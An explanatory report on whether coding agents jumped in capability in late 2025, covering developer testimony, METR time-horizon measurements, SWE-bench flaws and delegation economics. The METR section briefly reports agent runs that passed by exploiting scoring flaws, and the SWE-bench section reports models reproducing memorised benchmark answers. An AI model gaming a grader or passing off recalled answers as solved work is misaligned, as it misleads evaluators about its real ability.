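# Coding agents after late 2025: whether software work changed suddenly, and how fast organisations can absorb the change

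## The late-2025 claim, and how software gets made

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task described in words and then reads, edits, runs and tests code over many steps. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how widely developers use agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, defines one as a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to pursue a goal. The software around the model, called its harness, connects it to the tools and supplies files, memory and permissions. Some harnesses let the model run any command in a terminal, while others allow only a short list of commands. A project's own test suite is an especially useful tool because the agent can run it, see which tests fail and try again.

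Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI released Codex a little later. For most of that year, many programmers found the agents useful for some jobs and clumsy for others. Then, between November 2025 and January 2026, several well-known developers reported that agents had taken over most of their coding within weeks. People still disagree about how much the agents themselves improved in that time and how quickly companies can turn the change into more or better software.

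### The reports

The best-known report came from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, who posted it on X on 26 January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he did about 80% of his coding by hand and 20% through agents in November, and the proportions had reversed by December. He called this the biggest change to his workflow in roughly two decades of programming, and guessed that something similar was happening to a double-digit percentage of engineers. He thought that the agents had passed a "threshold of coherence" in about December, and that this had caused a "phase shift" in software engineering (as worded in *LLM Coding Notes*). He added that the models' intelligence was ahead of everything around it, including integrations with other software, organisational workflows and diffusion into the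 general workforce.

In the same post, Karpathy said he still watched the agents closely, because they made wrong assumptions and built on them, and sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He gained less from speed than from being able to take on projects that had not been worth the effort before, and to work on code he had known too little to touch.

Three months earlier, in October 2025, Karpathy had been sceptical. He told Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that this would be the decade of agents rather than the year of agents, and that "they just don't work". He did change his mind, but by less than you might think from the two quotations. By "agent" he meant something you could hire like an employee or intern. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), co-creator of the web framework Django, pointed out at the time that this was a stricter definition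 than usual. Karpathy also said in the interview that he used Claude and Codex daily and found them extremely impressive.

His complaint about coding itself came from one project, nanochat, which he had just built. It has about 8,000 lines of code covering the whole process of making a small ChatGPT, and he found agents "not net useful" there. For instance, he had written his own routine for keeping eight processors in step during training, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard component. Agents did help with more ordinary parts of the job, such as generating a report or rewriting an existing module in a language he knew less well, with tests to catch mistakes. So some of the difference between October and January may come from comparing an unusual codebase with everyday ones.

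Karpathy gave another account between those two dates, in a post on 26 December (reprinted in Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *Karpathy*, 2026). He wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He thought he could be ten times more powerful if he strung together what had become available "over the last ~year", and that failing to do so felt like a "skill issue". This account places much of the problem with the user and spreads the technical progress over a year. By February 2026 his view had hardened again, and Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with some "asterisks". His example was a video-analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes from a plain-English description, and that would have taken him a weekend three months before (The Decoder, *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable"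 now that AI agents actually work*).

Willison makes a more modest claim about the models, one that does not require a sudden leap. On 4 January 2026, Willison (2026) described them as getting incrementally better in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", beyond which they can solve many harder coding problems. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) also calls the November models incremental improvements that took agents from making frequent mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) explains that he used to correct Claude Code so often that it did not clearly speed him up, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model whose default result was generally right.

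This judgement partly reflects hindsight. His review on the day Opus 4.5 came out was titled *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025). By November 2026 he had counted two further inflection points and was undecided about a third, so he does not use the term to mark late 2025 as a unique break.

Martin Fowler, a long-standing writer on software design, took up Willison's phrase in a short article, *November Inflection* (May 2026). He gave particular credit to the pairing of Opus 4.5 with the Claude Code harness. He also cited the Christmas break, when people too busy to play with AI at work had a couple of weeks to try the new models. In LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026), Liz Fong-Jones, of the software company Honeycomb, added that people had learned to use the models better and that the tooling and guardrails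 around them had improved. Willison, in the same article, agreed that the holidays had an effect but thought the models themselves had changed too. He attributed this to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts and suits code because a computer can check whether an answer works.

These are mostly prominent people describing their own work, and several were working alone on projects they had chosen. Their accounts are good evidence of what was possible by January 2026, but rather poor evidence of what was typical.

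### Which models, and when

People who refer to "November" often confuse several releases. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) announced the model for ChatGPT on 12 November 2025. Developers could build it into their own tools from 13 November, the date many accounts give, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version for long coding jobs, followed on 19 November. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, the date in Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* advertised it as the best model in the world for coding. GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) shows.

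Willison's January remark and Fowler's article both put GPT-5.2 in November, but Willison's later pieces name GPT-5.1 instead. The slip matters a little, because programmers who agree that something happened disagree about which model caused it. Peter Steinberger, who created the document software PSPDFKit, called the step from GPT-5 and 5.1 to 5.2 "massive", in a remark that LeadDev quotes. That would put the break in December, too late to explain any change in programmers' habits in November.

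### From a request to a release

Nearly all of this testimony is about writing code, which is one stage of making software. Suppose users of an invoicing app want a button that downloads their invoices as a spreadsheet. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the path such a request usually takes on a platform like GitHub.

Somebody opens an issue, a page that describes the request and lets the team discuss details such as which columns the spreadsheet should have and whether to include cancelled invoices. Once the team agrees, a developer takes the issue and creates a branch, a separate line of the code where she can work without affecting anyone else. She writes the button and the function behind it, saving her work in commits, which are bundles of related changes, each with a short description, that the team can undo later. One commit might add the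 button, another the export function, and another the tests.

When the work is ready, she submits a pull request, which is a request to add her changes to the main code. Colleagues review it and may send it back, perhaps because the export would let one customer see another's invoices. When they are satisfied, they merge her branch into the main code. Customers get the button only when the team packages the main code into a release, with a version number and a list of changes.

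O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* lists product decisions, design reviews, quality assurance, compliance and infrastructure among the work that delays shipping. An agent that writes the export function in four minutes still leaves the question about cancelled invoices unanswered. Demirer and colleagues find that the later, human stages limit how much of a gain in coding reaches the finished product.

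### Three generations of tools

Kinds of AI tool differ in how far along this path they go. Autocomplete came first, with GitHub Copilot in June 2022. It suggests the next lines as the developer types, so she might write the name of the export function and accept the suggested body. She remains the author of the code and decides where everything goes. In October 2025 Karpathy still called this his "sweet spot", because placing the cursor and typing a few letters gave the model a lot of information about what he wanted, while explaining it in English took too much typing.

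Agents that work under supervision arrived in early 2025. The developer describes the export button in a sentence or two, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits several of them, runs the tests and revises. She watches as it works, approves changes and is responsible for fitting them into the project. Demirer and colleagues call these "sync" agents because person and machine work at the same time.

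"Async" agents work unattended. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue as she would to a colleague, and the agent works on a cloud machine, where it edits the code, runs the tests and pushes commits to a draft pull request. When it finishes, she reviews the result and either asks for revisions or merges it.

The table follows the scheme in which Demirer and colleagues match each kind of tool to the stages of production.

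| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agent | Unattended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Speeds up the developer | Writes, with developer review | Writes, with little or no review |
| Files | No role | Edits, with developer review | Edits, with little or no review |
| Commits | No role | Helps the developer | Produces them |
| Pull requests | No role | Helps the developer | Produces them |
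| Projects and releases | No role | No role | No role |

The last two columns overlap. Claude Code and Codex can work either way, depending on the size of the task and how closely the developer watches. *Agentic Much?* describes users who set the harness to accept every action the model proposes, some because they are trusting and some because they have a good test suite and a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where mistakes do little harm. A developer can therefore move from supervising to delegating in the same afternoon, with the same software, by checking less.

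### Three claims in "phase shift"

Karpathy's phrase combines a sudden improvement in what coding agents can do, a switch in how developers work and a jump in their output. Evidence for one of these changes may not support the others.

A step in capability is a larger rise in what agents can do than the existing trend predicts. Models improved throughout 2025, so Opus 4.5 beating its predecessor does not by itself show a step. Evidence for one would be a long series of results on comparable tasks, in which models released from November onwards score clearly above the trend set by earlier models. If Fowler is right about the pairing of model and harness, somebody also needs to run the older models in the newer harness to find out which of the two improved. Willison's account of his own experience could be entirely correct even if such a series showed no break.

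A switch in practice is a rapid change in how developers work, here from writing code to delegating it. Personal testimony is more reliable on this point, since people know roughly how much of their code they typed. The developer Armin Ronacher also polled 5,000 developers, and 44% said they now wrote less than a tenth of their code by hand, with another 26% writing between 10% and 50%. But a single poll can't show how quickly this changed. For that you would want answers from the same people before and after, or dated records of which changes came from agents. You would also want to know what kind of work they were doing, because addyo, who reports the poll in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, had felt the shift to 80% agent coding on new side-projects but found large existing applications with teams behind them very different. The timing could help separate the causes. If the holidays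 were the main cause, agent use should have risen in late December even among people on older models.

A jump in output means a rapid rise in the amount of finished, useful software. Lines of code are a bad measure of this because agents can write ten times as many as they need, and commits are only somewhat better. Better evidence would be the number of releases, how many people use them, and how many faults are found afterwards. Some software is still hard to account for. Chris Ashworth, who makes the theatre software QLab and had distrusted AI for two years, used Claude Code to build a polished lighting-design application in a few days. In remarks quoted by Willison, he says it has an audience of three people and that he could never have justified the time before. The application would add one to a count of new applications but almost nothing to a measure of total use. Much of what Karpathy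 valued in the change is of this kind.

Karpathy's point about intelligence running ahead of workflows needs a distinction between adoption and absorption. Adoption is the first or regular use of a tool, and absorption is the change in systems, skills and organisation that turns that use into more or better output. A firm whose developers start using Claude Code in January has adopted it that month, but it may take far longer to write tests the agent can rely on, decide which internal systems it may touch, and find people to review the extra pull requests. Karpathy described the same gap in his own work in his December post. He was already using agents every day but still had a long list of things to master, from prompts and memory to permissions and workflows, before he expected to get the tenfold gain.

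## Did the agents' abilities jump in late 2025?

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, keeps the best-known series of results on comparable coding tasks. It rates each model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's data at the time showed that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The series is therefore the natural place to look for a jump in capability in November 2025.

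### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's suite of tasks covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the tasks take people from a second to more than 20 hours. A typical task is to write a function or train a classifier, and a program marks the result pass or fail. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. These professionals have no background in the project, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer. Somebody who already knew the code would be faster.

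Each agent then attempts each task several times, and METR's staff look for runs that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% success on very short tasks and falls towards zero on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is how long the task takes a human. Each model has its own fitted values of h and β. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance of success is one half. β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β).

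METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes when the model came out, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Those horizons imply a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 has an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster.

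### The January 2026 revision

By the end of 2025 METR was running short of tasks that the newest models could fail. Only 14 of the 170 tasks in its original suite would take a person eight hours or more. The replacement, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, came out in January 2026 with 228 tasks, 31 of them that long. This narrowed the uncertainty for the strongest models, but they were still hard to tell apart. The upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR had also measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and relied on estimates for the others.

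The new suite also shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because estimates for older models went down and those for recent models went up. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR's explanation is that the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it has no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall, and I see no reason to disagree, but improving the test can make a change in the trend appear or disappear.

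### A test for a jump

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November, 109 days later. On the old suite the horizon doubled every 165 days, so it should have grown by a factor of 2^(109/165), or 1.6, between the two releases. The old suite's estimates were 2 hours 18 minutes for GPT-5 (a minute more than METR first published) and 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, a ratio of 2.1. On these figures, Opus 4.5's horizon was about a third longer than the trend predicted.

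The revision raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55%, to 214 minutes, and Opus 4.5's by only 11%, to 320. Opus 4.5's horizon is now 1.5 times GPT-5's, a little short of the 1.8 times predicted by the new doubling time of 131 days. METR also gives doubling times based only on models released since 2024, 109 days on the old task suite and 89 on the new, and these predict a larger increase.

| Task suite | Measured growth, GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 | Growth predicted by the trend since 2023 | Growth predicted by the trend since 2024 |
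|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Only the original suite, compared with the longer trend, shows much of a jump, and even that jump is modest. In August 2025, before Opus 4.5 was released, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, without any very large jumps. At that rate, the 2.1-fold increase on the original suite would have taken 144 days instead of 109, so Opus 4.5 was about five weeks early.

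The uncertainty in each model's estimate is much bigger than this. On the new suite, METR's interval runs from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and from 170 to 729 for Opus 4.5. Much of that uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite. Both models took the same tasks, so the ratio between their estimates is probably more reliable than either estimate. The ratio still fell from 2.1 to 1.5 when METR changed the suite. A later correction probably lowers it further, because METR (2026) found that a curve-fitting mistake had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a fifth and earlier models' by less.

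For programmers who used only one company's models, the size of the improvement depended on the company. Claude Opus 4.1, which METR added to its chart in the same week as GPT-5, had a horizon of 114 minutes on the old suite, and programmers who stayed with Claude got a 2.5-fold increase by late November. Over nearly the same period, OpenAI's best coding model went from 138 minutes to 173, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This may partly explain why Willison and Fowler both gave so much credit to Opus 4.5. Claude's larger gain isn't evidence that the frontier jumped, though, because Anthropic was behind in August and some of its gain was catching up.

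METR's figures can't settle Fowler's suggestion that the pairing with Claude Code was the key factor, because neither of the two systems METR used to test the models was Claude Code. When METR moved from its own test software to another system, it ran five models on the same original tasks in both. Opus 4.5's result fell from 289 minutes to 270 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, but only two older models showed a statistically significant difference. The test software can therefore affect the results, but some of the variation is noise.

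A trend in doublings also treats every doubling as the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming this, and estimated from the data how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily with each doubling outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are both past the flat stretch, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. But earlier models gained some easy doublings on the way up from GPT-4's few minutes, and a trend that includes those may predict too long a time horizon for Opus 4.5. I'd take this as a reason not to read the shortfall on the new suite as a real slowdown.

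*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by another LessWrong user (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that uncertainty about human completion times changes the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR's series is good evidence of fast growth over several years, but it is poorly suited to finding a break within one autumn and would probably miss a step as large as the one the old suite seemed to show.

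### Readings since, and the end of the scale

Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours. That is 2.2 times the January figure for Opus 4.5, while a 131-day doubling time predicts a 1.5-fold increase between the two releases. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecasts already felt much too conservative. But she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the interval around it ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

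An estimate like this can depend on very few tasks. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Without them, most models' horizons move by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would put it slightly below the trend. Nearly all of the difference comes from a handful of machine-learning optimisation tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 completed every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop is so large only because a few tasks strongly affect the estimate.

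Opus 4.6 was also close to the upper limit of the task suite, which has no task longer than 30 hours. With so few long tasks, the fitted curve depends heavily on results from short ones. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on these trivial tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so the curve reached 50% at a longer task length. One of the measure's main developers had already warned, in a January note from METR (2026), that many people overstate how precise these numbers are.

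By May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, METR's page carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and growth on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

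Those figures fit steady growth reasonably well. A 40-hour week is 7.5 times the January reading for Opus 4.5, or nearly three doublings, which would take ten and a half months at that rate. The match is only rough because the suites differ. Growth may also have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, as given by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But faster growth over the following year would look different from a jump in a single month.

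### What a passing test leaves out

METR's software tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which makes them easier than most paid work. The November update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. The closest equivalent in ordinary programming is whether a project's maintainers would accept a change.

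SWE-bench Verified, long the standard benchmark for coding agents, doesn't measure this. It consists of 500 real bug reports from twelve popular Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a fix of its own. It succeeds if hidden tests that used to fail now pass and other tests still pass. Epoch AI describes the problems as mostly simple bugs.

METR (2026) asked four active maintainers, from three of the twelve projects, to review 296 AI-written changes as though they were real pull requests. Five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the changes. METR also included 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before, and didn't tell the reviewers whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, which shows how much reviewers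 vary. METR therefore scaled the models' results against that rate, so 34% acceptance counts as 50%.

Even with this allowance, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their work than when the automatic grader did. Some changes failed to fix the bug or broke something else, while others worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions. Scores from the maintainers also rose more slowly with newer models, by about 10 points a year less than scores from the automatic grader, but METR regards this as weak evidence because the result depends on which models you include.

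The study probably makes agents look worse than they are in practice. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise. METR says it is not claiming that agents are incapable of passing review, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. A more serious limit for the question of late 2025 is that the newest model tested, Sonnet 4.5, was released before November. Still, most of the improvement between Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which makes reviewing much less irritating but isn't measured by tests that only check whether the bug is fixed.

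SWE-bench Verified had other flaws by then. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, a period that includes all the releases people credit with the change. This small rise is weak evidence that little changed, because many of the benchmark's problems were faulty. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Some tests required a particular function name that the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix with any other name would fail. A model that solved every fair problem and had never seen the answers might therefore get about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

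Some models had also seen answers. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or details of the problem statements from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them showed that it remembered a parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. In a later audit of coding evaluations, OpenAI found similar faults elsewhere and noted that tests from real pull requests are written to check one particular change, not every acceptable solution.

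FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is meant to measure what maintainers care about. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what they would merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says that grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's checklist, which covers whether the change works, breaks anything or follows the project's conventions. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 the following month reports a score of 49.1% for that model, the highest in its comparison.

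A year after the supposed threshold, the leading model still failed about half of a hard set of tasks when "mergeable" was the standard. Cognition chose difficult problems, so this doesn't mean that half of everyday changes are unacceptable. We also can't tell from this figure what happened in November 2025 unless somebody runs GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on the same tasks. But a model can reach a working week on METR's scale and still have a lot of its code rejected. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found something similar at the research organisation Epoch AI, where six models attempted the staff's own work tasks and none met the standard for an employee.

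### A threshold without a break

None of this refutes Willison's more modest claim that ordinary improvements took the models past a threshold where they became much more useful. Crossing such a threshold need not produce a break in any score. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as degrees Celsius do. A small gain on a benchmark can make a model far more useful, while a large one may hardly change what people do with it.

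On METR's curve, the chance of success on a one-hour task rises from about 74% to about 80%, if you take the January horizons of 214 and 320 minutes and the slope implied by GPT-5's first results. That means roughly one fewer failure in every twenty such tasks. Whether that changes how somebody works depends on how serious a failure is for them and how close they already were to their delegation threshold, the success rate above which giving a task to an agent takes less human time than doing it by hand.

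I find this more plausible than a sudden leap in the models, but it is rather easy to fit to the facts. With steady progress, someone is always crossing some threshold, so the argument needs a reason why so many people crossed at about the same time. The Christmas break could be one reason, and Anthropic's catching up could be another. If the argument is right, people with harder or more unusual code should switch later, and there should be more "inflection points" as agents become good enough for other kinds of work. Willison's two later inflection points fit, as does Karpathy's trouble with nanochat while agents were already helping him with routine jobs. A proper test would need dated records of the work the same developers handed to agents, sorted by difficulty.

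## Why a small gain in reliability can change who writes the code

Suppose a task takes a developer H minutes by hand. She can give it to an agent instead, which costs her c minutes to write the instructions and check the result. The agent succeeds with probability p, and when it fails she does the task herself. If she delegates, her expected time is

c + (1 − p)H

Delegating saves her time when this is less than H, which simplifies to

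p > c/H

The ratio c/H is her delegation threshold. It is low for tasks that are tedious to do but quick to explain and check.

Suppose a task has H = 60 minutes and c = 30 minutes, so the threshold is 50%. At p = 0.45, delegating would take 63 minutes, and she does every such task by hand. At p = 0.55, it takes 57 minutes, and if she cares only about time, she delegates them all.

| Agent's success rate | Time if she delegates | Time she actually spends | Tasks the agent completes |
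|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 63 minutes | 60 minutes | None |
| 55% | 57 minutes | 57 minutes | 55% |
| 80% | 42 minutes | 42 minutes | 80% |
| 90% | 36 minutes | 36 minutes | 90% |

At the threshold, both options take her the same time, so switching there causes no jump in the time she spends. Beyond it, each extra percentage point of reliability saves her 0.6 minutes. The way she works can therefore change abruptly while her output rises smoothly, which is one way to understand Willison's "invisible capability line".

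The share of code that agents write is also a poor guide to the time they save. If instructions and checking took 45 minutes instead of 30, an agent that completed 80% of the tasks would save her only three minutes per task on average. Karpathy's move from 20% to 80% agent coding could therefore have increased his output a lot or hardly at all.

OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, *GDPval* (2025), uses nearly the same formula, but adds the model's running time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the inputs. An expert needs 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review a draft, which GPT-5 produces in about 4.5 minutes. Graders rated GPT-5's draft better than the expert's work 39% of the time. On those figures the threshold is 28%, so GPT-5 is well past it, but the expected speed-up is only 1.12 times. Even if every draft were acceptable, review time would limit the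 speed-up to about 3.6 times. The tasks aren't all software, and the formula leaves out the time it takes to write instructions, but the example shows that a tool can become reliable enough to be worth using well before it saves much time.

### Watching the agent or leaving it alone

A fall in c can produce a real jump in output. Suppose the agent needs 40 minutes to attempt the 60-minute task, and instructions and checking take the developer 15. If she has to watch the run, c is 55 minutes and her threshold is 92%. With p = 0.8, delegating would take 67 minutes of her time, longer than doing the task by hand. If she can leave the run alone, c is 15 minutes and the threshold drops to 25%. Delegating then takes 27 minutes of her time per task, so she can get through more than twice as many tasks as she could by hand, even though the agent is no more reliable than before.

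These 27 minutes are her own working time. The task still takes 67 minutes on average from start to finish, so she gains only if she has something else to do while the agent runs. Switching between jobs also takes time. If she needed ten minutes to work out where things stood each time she came back, the 27 minutes would become 37.

Leaving the agent alone probably lowers p, since nobody stops it when it takes a wrong turn. But in this example, p could fall to 0.5 and she would still spend only 45 minutes. A better reason to keep watching is that the agent might do damage that the formula ignores, such as deleting files. A sandbox could remove most of that worry in a day. A slightly more reliable model might also be enough for her to stop watching, if it does alarming things less often.

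Most people seem to have loosened their supervision gradually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions, so they were still paying attention.

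Long unattended runs were rare. The median turn, the time from Claude starting work to stopping, lasted about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out, and Anthropic infers that the models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, part of the change in late 2025 came from users catching up with what agents could already do. But individual users could have changed abruptly on different dates and still produced a smooth overall trend, and new users were joining fast.

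Inside Anthropic, delegating work to the agent became more worthwhile in two ways between August and December. Claude Code's success rate on staff members' hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

### How errors compound

On a long task, a small change in how often the agent gets each step right has a large effect on p. If the agent gets each of n steps right with probability r, it completes the task with probability rⁿ. Over 50 steps, 98% reliability per step gives 36% success, and 99% gives 61%. The developer with a threshold of 50% would therefore write the code themselves at 98% reliability and give the task to the agent at 99%.

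*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same reasoning to work out how long a task can be before the success rate drops to a chosen level, s. The length is ln(s)/ln(r) steps, where r is the agent's reliability on each step. At 50% success, the agent with 98% reliability can handle 34 steps and the one with 99% can handle 69. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of the task, although a test of single steps would show a gain of only one percentage point.

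This calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, whatever happened before it, and that a single mistake ruins the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also reports that real models do not keep a constant accuracy over a long task, and models may correct their mistakes. Coding agents can also run tests. If good tests let the agent with 98% reliability find and repair three out of four of its errors, only 0.5% of steps leave a lasting mistake. Its success rate over 50 steps then rises from 36% to 78%, a larger gain than the developer would get from the better model.

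Errors also tend to cluster in particular tasks. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its 50-step tasks and has 96% reliability per step on the other half. Its average reliability per step is still 98%, but it completes about 56% of the tasks instead of 36%, because the errors fall on fewer of them.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied simple compounding to METR's results. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task, which gives its success rate a half-life. He withdrew this in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis in which every model's failure rate falls over the course of a task. Agents therefore do better on long tasks than simple compounding suggests, and worse on short ones. On a task four times as long as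 the agent's 50% time horizon, the revised curve gives about 20% success, compared with 6% under the constant rate. On a task a tenth as long as the horizon, it gives 84% instead of 93%.

A failure rate that falls as agents work may reflect a mixture of suitable and hopeless tasks, since the hopeless ones tend to fail early, rather than agents becoming more careful. Very high reliability is even harder to estimate. According to Ord, two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99% time horizons that differ by a factor of 20. A developer who needs 99% reliability therefore can't use the data to determine how long a task to hand over.

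### Handing over several steps at once

The delegation threshold treats each task as separate, but a developer can also ask an agent to do several steps in a row and check only the end result. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) build an economic theory on this in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. (Demirer also co-wrote *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, with different colleagues.) In their model, a person either does a step by hand or has the AI try it repeatedly until the result passes her check. If each check takes c minutes, delegating the step takes c/p minutes on average, so the threshold for a single step is again c/H.

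An "AI chain" is a run of consecutive steps with one check at the end. Chaining avoids the checks in between, but every step has to succeed in the same attempt. The expected checking time is therefore the time for one final check divided by the product of all the steps' success rates.

Their example has two steps, a hard one that takes 6 minutes by hand and an easy one that takes 8 (the units are only illustrative). In software, the hard step might be finding the cause of a bug and the easy one writing the fix. Checking the AI's work takes 3.5 minutes for the hard step and 4 for the easy one. The AI's quality, α, ranges from 0 to 1. The AI succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard step with probability α¹¹.

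| AI quality | Cheapest arrangement | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.50 | Person does both steps | 14 minutes |
| 0.50 to about 0.92 | AI does the easy step | Falls from 14 to 10.3 minutes |
| Above about 0.92 | AI does both, with one check at the end | Falls from 10.3 to 4 minutes |

When the chain first becomes worthwhile, the AI gets the hard step right only 42% of the time. On its own, that step would still be quicker by hand, taking 6 minutes compared with 8.4 minutes for repeated AI attempts and checks. The developer still hands it over because she would have to check the fix either way, and she no longer has to check the diagnosis separately.

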